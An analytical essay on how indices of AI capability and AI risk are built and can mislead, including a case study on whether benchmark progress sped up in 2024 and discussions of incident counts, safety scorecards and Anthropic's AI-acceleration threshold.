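Chain drift also occurred in the earlier example, where the arithmetic mean rose by 56% even though two populations had returned to their original sizes. The LPI's geometric mean prevents this if the same populations stay in the index with the same weights. If populations enter and leave the index, a chained index can include a population's decline but not its later recovery.

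The LPI handles new components better than a plain average of scores does. It compares each population only with itself, so adding a small population doesn't lower the index. An AI index could similarly average the change on each test and let a new test contribute only after its first year, which would have avoided the drop from 73 to 50. But the comparison with wildlife is imperfect, because equal gains on two benchmarks need not mean equal progress. An index-maker could also keep such an index from ever slowing down by always dropping tests when their scores levelled off and adding others whose scores were about to rise quickly.

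### A price index adjusted for capability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the treatment of replacements can affect an index. It combines 21,024 posted prices for AI models with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. A matched-model index, which compares each model's price only with its own price in earlier months, fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But AI companies mostly keep the prices of existing models the same and release better models at similar prices. Customers who switch to the new models get more capability for their money, but the matched-model index does not record this gain.

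Zhu's main index therefore estimates how price depends on capability and month, and tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. Posted prices rose slightly on average, so the whole decline came from better models.

To limit the problems of chaining, Zhu uses a rolling window. The regression compares all the months in the window at once, then the window moves forward and Zhu splices the new estimate onto the existing series. Within a window, the index cannot drift when the same models' prices return to their old level. Splicing can still introduce some drift, but it means that published figures for earlier months don't have to change every time new data arrive.

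The capability scale also has to remain comparable when tests are replaced. Zhu uses ten benchmarks as anchors, chosen because each still separates recent models and has at least ten scores for models from before July 2024 and ten for models from after. The software first estimates the difficulty and slope of these ten, then holds them fixed while it estimates the other 54 benchmarks. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the whole scale, but any fault in the anchors affects all the other estimates.

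Zhu checked the anchors for such faults. Six of the nine that the test could assess worked differently for older and newer models, as they would if their questions had leaked into training data. Removing these six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But under two of three statistical treatments, it lowered the estimated yearly price decline by 0.40 or 0.51 on the logarithmic scale. Under the third, the full estimate was 0.51, and removing the anchors made a smaller difference of 0.17, which could have been due to chance. A link between old and new tests can therefore be good enough to rank models but unreliable for measuring how fast things are changing.

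### Freezing old scores

An index-maker who joins tests with IRT must also decide whether to freeze published scores. In the summer of 2026, an independent analyst tried this on a personal blog, using Artificial Analysis leaderboards from the Internet Archive that covered four versions of the index. The analyst estimated the difficulty of each new test from models that already had scores, then used those tests to place newer models. With OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1,200 points, GPT-4 Turbo had 530 and the best model of summer 2026 had about 1,900, so the fall from 69 to 61 became a large rise.

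Old scores did not change when new tests were added, but the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence of accuracy. As a better check, the analyst re-estimated old models' scores from the new tests alone and reports that they stayed within 1%, while the same version change moved the published index by about 30%. The code is unpublished, so others can't tell how much this result depends on the choice of models or settings. The analyst's projections use two different rates of progress, 302 and 519 points a year, so keeping old scores fixed does not establish how fast the frontier is moving.

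Freezing also preserves mistakes. If o1's original tests overstated its capability relative to other models, the error would distort the estimated difficulty of every test linked through it, much as an error in the 1970s carries through the LPI.

### How far the ECI revises the past

Epoch AI takes the other approach and lets past scores change. It periodically updates the data and re-estimates the whole index. Only the two anchor models' scores stay fixed, and its *Epoch Capabilities Index* allows for revisiting even those as models and benchmarks are added. A new result for one model can therefore change the score of another that hasn't been tested in years.

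The method can change as well. Epoch switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A blog post that month, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), objected to the new method. Leading models are the most likely to reach 100% on a benchmark, so how those scores are clipped would mainly affect the recent end of the trend.

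GPT-4's score gives an idea of how large revisions can be. It was 125.8 in Epoch's retrospective analysis and 122 in a later copy of Epoch's data on the site Globaia. The difference of almost four points is well within GPT-4's published range, and some of it may come from the additional early models in the retrospective analysis. But the lower score widens the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from about 24 points to 28, which makes progress between them look about 16% faster, although neither model has changed.

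## Case study: did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the speedup may come from the benchmarks rather than the models. METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, but Lewis suspects that the two measures share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

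### Two lines that meet in April 2024

Epoch AI re-estimated the index for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the models that set a new record when they came out, which left 17, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

Here t is the date in years and t* is the date of the break. The index rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c points a year after it. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the two ends of the period, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

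| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The intervals come from redrawing the dataset at random many times and repeating the whole analysis.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters and on which lower scores are better. The two lines had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. When Epoch resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

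Epoch notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after the end of the interval for the break. A sudden jump in the autumn could still produce a break in the spring, because two joined lines fitted to the data cannot include a jump, so the steeper line has to start before it.

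### How much 17 models can show

Epoch published its scores, so anyone can pick out the 17 record-setting models and repeat the fit. Only six of them came out before the break. Four (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) appeared within 97 days, between December 2021 and March 2022, and the other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Leaving out the first three models while keeping the break where it is increases the speed-up to 3.6 times, with slopes of 4.5 points a year before the break and 16.0 after. The later slope is therefore fairly secure, but the earlier one depends on a handful of old models with sparse scores.

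Epoch also notes that it did not compare the two lines with smooth exponential growth. A quadratic curve, which speeds up steadily without a break, suggests how that comparison might have gone. The table includes the usual small-sample correction to AIC and each curve's prediction for 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Curve fitted to the 17 records | AIC | AIC, corrected | Predicted record in April 2026 |
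|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50 | 155.5 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48 | 161.1 |
| Two lines | 43.6 | 47 | 160.9 |

Epoch gives odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of two lines over one, but the correction lowers them to about 4 to 1. The quadratic does nearly as well as the two lines. The 17 records therefore favour a speed-up, but provide little evidence on whether it was sudden or gradual.

The later scores point the same way. In a 2026 dataset, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, which is 1.5 points below the two-line prediction and 3.9 above the single line. Re-estimating the index had barely moved the older scores. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, went from 125.8 to 126.0. (The June 2023 version has 121.8, so the score of 122 on the site Globaia probably belongs to that version and is not a revision.)

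### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question with a stricter test. It fitted eight curves, including exponential growth and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the models released up to a certain point. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures:

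- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

Progress sped up on the first three measures. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The findings held when Epoch interpolated between records day by day, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

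WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

The three measures that show a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. The ECI and the mathematics index also share benchmarks.

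The ECI and METR's time horizon show speed-ups of different sizes at different dates. In its original analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up in METR's data to October 2024, six months after the one in the ECI, and estimated it at 40%, compared with 85% for the ECI.

### The case that the benchmarks changed

Lewis notes that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do well. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those released earlier. Epoch's original software applied a mild penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, and without it the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep.

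The other measures seem to fit this account. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and it shows no break. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. The bend in that index looks smaller to Lewis than the bend in the ECI, as one would expect if the change in slopes caused the bend. Lewis admits that this impression may be biased in favor of the argument.

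Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The dividing line at 2024 is arbitrary, some release dates came from web searches, and Lewis did not refit the index on selected benchmarks because too little data would have remained to show a trend. The newer benchmarks might also only appear steeper because most of the models in the data are recent. These models score near the maximum on older benchmarks, which makes the slopes of those benchmarks hard to estimate.

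Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped write the paper behind the ECI, commented on a draft of the post, though Lewis notes that this does not imply agreement. No one responded to the argument about 2024 in the comments below the post. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, but did not say whether they agree with him about the speed-up.

### Do steeper benchmarks create a speed-up?

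Steeper benchmarks do not by themselves bend the ECI trend, because the index corrects for slope. They bend it only if the software misestimates the slopes or the benchmarks do not follow the assumed link function.

The penalty on slopes may be one source of error. If the unpenalised slopes are right, the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but the index used a ratio of only 1.5. It would then overstate gains on new benchmarks by a third relative to gains on old ones. If we assume, crudely, that only old benchmarks measured progress before the break and only new ones after it, correcting this would reduce the speed-up from 1.85 to about 1.4.

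WeirdML also supports Lewis's account less than it seems to. A shallow slope makes an index noisier but does not straighten an accelerating trend, because the index corrects for shallow slopes too. WeirdML's straight line fits Lewis's account, but it equally fits a real speed-up limited to the skills developers trained.

A change in the subjects tested is harder to rule out. Suppose that models improve at constant rates of eight points a year in general knowledge and 15 points a year in reasoning. An index that mostly tests knowledge until 2024 and mostly tests reasoning afterwards will speed up from about eight points a year to about 15, even though the models are improving no faster in either subject. Correcting the slopes would not remove this apparent acceleration.

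If this version of the argument is right, reasoning was already improving at the faster rate before 2024. Epoch's mathematics index is evidence against this, because it covers a single subject and still shows progress speeding up. This evidence is not conclusive, because the school competition problems in MATH Level 5 may require different skills from the research-level problems in FrontierMath.

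The sources of the scores also make a spurious speed-up less likely. Epoch AI took many of the scores on older benchmarks from developers' own reports, but it runs some of the newer benchmarks itself. If developers published their better results, the index overstates how capable the early models were and understates how much later models improved on them.

### The join in METR's tasks

METR gave every model the same tasks, so newer tests replacing older ones cannot explain a bend in the time horizon trend. Lewis points instead to the change from short to longer tasks within the suite. It combines 66 very short tasks, which METR calls software atomic actions, with longer ones, mostly from a collection called HCAST. Lewis estimates that the short tasks make up about the easiest quarter of the suite, and observes that progress speeds up once models score more than about 25%. If the longer tasks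 separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

The dates do not fit this well. The table shows average scores and time horizons from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data.

| Model | Released | Average score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 16% | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 40% | 9 minutes |
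| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 48% | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70% | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% | 289 minutes |

GPT-3.5 scored 21%, so the frontier passed 25% with GPT-4, in March 2023. If the join caused the bend, progress should have sped up then. But the horizon doubled only about every 8.5 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then about every 4.3 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Both periods lie beyond the join, so the join does not explain the difference. These rates depend on a few models with wide margins of error (GPT-4's horizon could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 minutes).

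Lewis also gives a theoretical reason to expect long tasks to separate models more sharply. When every step of a long task must succeed, a small gain on each step becomes a large gain on the whole task. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right completes it 61% of the time. The same two models complete a five-step task 95% and 98% of the time.

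But METR's measure already accounts for this. The first model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row and the second has an even chance of completing 138, so the second model's horizon is one doubling longer. Doubling a model's horizon changes its success rate on a task of n steps by as much as it would change the success rate of a model with twice the horizon on a task of 2n steps. Under Lewis's assumption, long tasks therefore separate models no more sharply than short ones on the logarithmic scale that METR uses.

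The practical evidence that the two sets differ is better. In its original paper, METR found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone. A difference in slopes would also explain why making Claude Opus 4.6 succeed at every short task lowered its estimated horizon. Joining the two sets may therefore distort the long-run trend from GPT-2 onwards, even if it does not explain a change of pace in 2024.

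METR's comparison of the periods also lacks new data for the earliest models. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it carried over the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The trend since 2019 came out the same as before, with a doubling every 196 days, but its slow early part still depends on the old suite.

Errors in the human times had little effect on the doubling time in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The one untested problem is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional and make the published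 doubling time differ from the true one.

### Two developers on one scale

Epoch's software doesn't use release dates, so a fault in the ECI's scale can only stretch or squeeze a particular range of scores. The two lines meet at a score of about 129. If the scale were stretched above that score, every developer would seem to speed up when its models passed that score, whatever the year.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that this did not happen. OpenAI's models began improving faster and soon accounted for most of the frontier, while Anthropic's kept improving at roughly their old pace. Epoch AI's scores support this.

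| | Up to mid-2024 | From mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5 points a year (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 15.0 points a year (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 11.5 points a year (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.9 points a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |

Both companies' scores passed 129 in mid-2024 or shortly after. If a stretched scale explained the whole 1.85-fold speed-up, Anthropic's true pace would have dropped from 11.5 to 7.5 points a year just as the stretching began, while OpenAI's would still have risen by about 80%. That is possible but contrived. But the early scores are uncertain. Claude 2's score ranges from 106 to 125.5, so Anthropic's pace before mid-2024 could have been much lower or higher than 11.5 points a year.

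The comparison is weaker evidence against the argument about subject matter. Anthropic's models have tended to be weaker at very hard mathematics than their general level suggests, and OpenAI's stronger. A shift towards mathematics benchmarks would therefore favour OpenAI. It would also favour reasoning models over others, which matches the data. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models.

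The evidence favours a real speed-up in software and mathematics during 2024. METR's trend steepened even though its tasks stayed the same, and a stretched scale is a poor explanation for the record of individual developers. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The benchmarks may well have exaggerated it, and a speed-up of 30% or 40% would be consistent with most of the data.

### A second speed-up?

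Later reports again describe faster progress. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours, and that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is no faster than the 89-day doubling time METR had estimated in January for the period since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, which created a new join between old and new tasks close to the frontier.

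The update also covered tasks that are hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models performed, not how quickly they improved, but they support Epoch's warning against assuming that the speed-up in coding and mathematics extends to everything else.

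The strongest claim of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, including unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since that month, and that the cause remains uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

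As in 2024, more than one curve fits the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores were fitted quite well by a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

The public frontier shows no clear second break up to mid-2026. It rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 161 in June 2026, the score ProPakistani reports for Claude Fable 5. That is about 13 points a year, slightly below the rate after April 2024. Progress in Anthropic's public models did speed up, to roughly 20 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.

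None of this shows directly whether progress sped up in 2024, because METR's comparison starts in March 2024 and leaves out almost all of the slower period. It would be indirect evidence if nostalgebraist is right about the cause. He attributes both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's a year later to large-scale training of models to reason. If progress sped up at each company when it adopted the same training method, at different dates and different scores, the measurement scale is unlikely to be the cause.

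### Results that would separate the two accounts

The most direct test would be to run old and new models on the same reasoning problems and leave out the older knowledge tests. If progress really sped up, reasoning scores should start rising faster in 2024. If the change in subject matter caused the apparent speedup, they should have been rising steeply and steadily since before 2024. Existing reasoning benchmarks are too hard for this test, because models from 2022 and 2023 would score close to zero on most of them. Someone would have to write easier problems of the same kind, and developers would have to keep their old models available.

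Epoch could run an easier test with existing scores by refitting the ECI using only benchmarks on which models from both before and after April 2024 score in the middle range. Fewer benchmarks would mean wider margins of error, so finding no break would be weak evidence against a speed-up. But a break of similar size to the original would be hard to attribute to new benchmarks.

METR could do something similar by retesting its oldest models on the new suite and fitting the long tasks separately from the short ones. GPT-4 and its successors can already do some of the long tasks, which gives about a year of results before the disputed break. If the doubling time on those tasks alone still shortens in 2024, the join cannot be the reason.

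## Indices of AI risk and safety

The main argument for combining capability benchmarks into one number is that their results mostly agree. That argument is much weaker for risk. A model can be harmless in nine respects and dangerous in a tenth, and its safety in the other nine does not reduce the damage it can do.

### One dangerous ability is enough

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively. A model with a true success rate below about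 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore shows the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Suppose that a risk index averages ten areas, each scored from 0 (no danger) to 100.

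| | Nine other areas | Network attacks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 each | 0 | 18 |
| Newer model | 8 each | 100 | 17.2 |

An index that averages risk scores can fall slightly, making a newer model look safer, even though the model can now break into a well-protected network. Letting a low score offset a high one is often reasonable in a capability index, because a customer may accept weaker maths in return for better coding. It is misleading in a risk index because an attacker uses the model's most dangerous ability, however low its other scores are.

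Adding risks together gives a meaningful total if each area is measured by expected harm (the probability of an event times the damage it would do). One very large danger would then dominate the total, as it should. But if an index averages scores from 0 to 100 across ten equally weighted areas, no danger can add more than ten points, whether it threatens one company or a national power grid.

OpenAI rates cyber capability separately from other dangers, so a good result in another area cannot lower the cyber rating. Constantin reports that the UK results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach its "Critical" level.

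An average can also hide a change within one area. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own tests. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on one set of tests. On another, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" ones. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the newer model was about twice as good, but on the UK network GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

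These results are compatible because a small gain on each step of a long task can produce a large gain on the whole task. In IRT terms, the network probably has a very steep slope, so the jump is weak evidence that the underlying ability also jumped. For people who defend networks, however, whether a model can finish an attack matters more than its average score.

### More harm, more use or more reporting?

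The most familiar trend in AI risk is a count of incidents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

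Three things can raise such a count:

recorded incidents = users × incidents per user × share of incidents recorded

A 55% rise could come from any of them. The table shows how incidents per user would have changed under different assumptions about the other two.

| Growth in users | Same share recorded | Share recorded up by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +24% | −1% |
| 55% | 0% | −20% |
| 100% | −22% | −38% |

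If, hypothetically, the number of users grew from 600 million to 1 billion, the rate would fall from 0.39 recorded incidents per million users to 0.36, even though total incidents rose by more than half. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population in three years and that 88% of organisations have adopted AI. These figures suggest rapid growth, but calculating the actual rate for each year requires the number of users in both 2024 and 2025, counted in the same way.

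The number of users may also be the wrong denominator. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week gives it far fewer chances to cause harm than someone who leaves an AI agent working all day. Total incidents can also rise while the rate per user falls. If the number of users doubles and each is 22% less likely to suffer an incident, governments and courts still have 56% more incidents to deal with.

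Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. But both depend on journalists, so wider news coverage of AI would raise both counts even if nothing else changed. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The AI Incident Database also relies on human editors, which makes its records better but slower to appear. It keeps adding incidents to earlier years, so its count for the latest year is likely to be too low at first, which could make a rising trend seem to level off.

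A survey of organisations does not depend on news coverage. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes an increase, because among organisations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remaining 28% of affected organisations in 2024 and 21% in 2025 presumably had more than five incidents or gave no number. If these remaining organisations averaged nine or more incidents, the average number per affected organisation fell.

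The LPI compares each population only with itself, so adding a survey site doesn't by itself raise the index. An incident database has no fixed sites, so every additional reporter or volunteer can increase the total.

A count also gives every incident the same weight, so a total of 362 would be the same if one of those incidents had killed thousands of people. The total depends, too, on how editors divide events into incidents. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include a wave of romance scams that used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong. An editor could enter the wave as one incident or as one for each victim.

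### How a D becomes part of a C+

Scorecards grade what companies do about risk instead of counting harm. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, from July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) converts the letter grades to numbers on the American school scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

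The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave the three leading companies these grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | B− | C+ | C− |
| Information sharing | A− | B | C |
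| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |

Existential safety concerns how well a company has prepared for the most severe failures of AI. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ doesn't show its D in this domain because its other grades are better. The overall scores are close to a plain average of the six domains. Anthropic's letter grades average 2.5, and its overall score is 2.67, a difference that could be explained by rounding each letter down from a more exact score. If the domains count equally, dropping from a D to an F in existential safety would lower Anthropic's overall score by about 0.17 points and leave its grade at C+.

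Grading each company by its weakest domain would give all three a D. That grade would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether any company is ready for a severe failure. It would not help compare the three, though, and a company could improve in five domains without changing its grade.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences in score. In the 2025 edition, DeepSeek got a D for a score of 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for 0.98.

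Between the two editions, the institute added a company, Mistral, and increased the number of indicators from 35 to 37. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the newer scores.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | F |

The first three changes are too small to count as a decline, since two new indicators or one stricter reviewer could have caused them. The other two are larger. An F means less than 0.7 on the usual scale, so xAI lost at least 0.47 points and DeepSeek at least 0.32. Neither company answered the 2026 survey, so their grades may reflect how little they disclosed as well as how they manage risk. Still, a company that won't describe its safety practices gives outsiders some reason for concern.

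eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves, and are more useful for comparing how companies govern themselves.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether safety benchmarks, which test models' behaviour directly, measure anything separate from general capability. The paper computed a capability score for dozens of models, using the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models scored as less safe.

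Suppose a safety index averages scores on a test of truthfulness, which rise with general ability, and scores on a test of resistance to attack, which don't. A new generation of models raises the truthfulness score from 50 to 80 and leaves the resistance score at 60. The index rises from 55 to 70, although the new models are no harder to misuse.

Users still benefit when models give fewer false answers, whatever caused the improvement. A high correlation with capability mainly shows that the test is a poor measure of what safety research has added. As with capability benchmarks, the correlation depends on which models are included.

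More recent results show that some safety measures don't improve with capability. Stanford HAI reports that hallucination rates for 26 models ranged from 22% to 94% on AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, compared with 61% for its much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The wording of a question can affect a model's score as much as its subject. KaBLE tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. When a question attributes a false belief to another person, newer models get 95% right and older ones 79%. When the user holds the false belief, the figures fall to 62.6% and 52.5%. An index that included only the first kind of question would make the problem look nearly solved.

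Safety ratings also depend on test conditions. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its defences.

Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible behaviour, such as privacy, consistently made others worse. This weakens the case for a single safety score, because the average of qualities that trade off against one another can stay flat while all of them change. Averaging capability benchmarks loses fairly little information, because their scores share a common factor.

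Anyone building such an index would also be short of data. Of the leading models that Stanford HAI checked, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine common safety and responsibility benchmarks. Developers run their own safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

### Anthropic's index and a threshold of two

Some companies use capability indices to decide whether their own research has become dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

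Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI to track the pace, and includes it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety (Anthropic, 2026). Third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe Anthropic's index as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not comparable with the public ECI because few scores connect the internal tests to Epoch's public data. Anthropic fits two joined straight lines and divides the later slope by the earlier one, as Epoch did for the public index.

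The ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the two lines met, according to *Section 2*, another page of the same notes. With a threshold of two, the choice of meeting point could determine whether the ratio exceeded it.

Anthropic later fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only one point above Anthropic's line. It could not lower the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation uses only the frontier.

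METR's November estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

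A small error in one model's score could push the ratio across the threshold. Suppose the index had been rising by 13.6 points a year and then rises by 26 points in a year. The ratio is 1.91, but if the newest model's score is two points too low, the true ratio is 2.06.

A false alarm is likely if the early pace is underestimated, for example because few of the internal tests were run on older models. Anthropic might then hold back a model or spend effort on precautions it doesn't yet need. A missed alarm is likely if the newest models score near the maximum on most tests, so their latest gains barely register. Research could then speed up beyond what the company's precautions were designed for.

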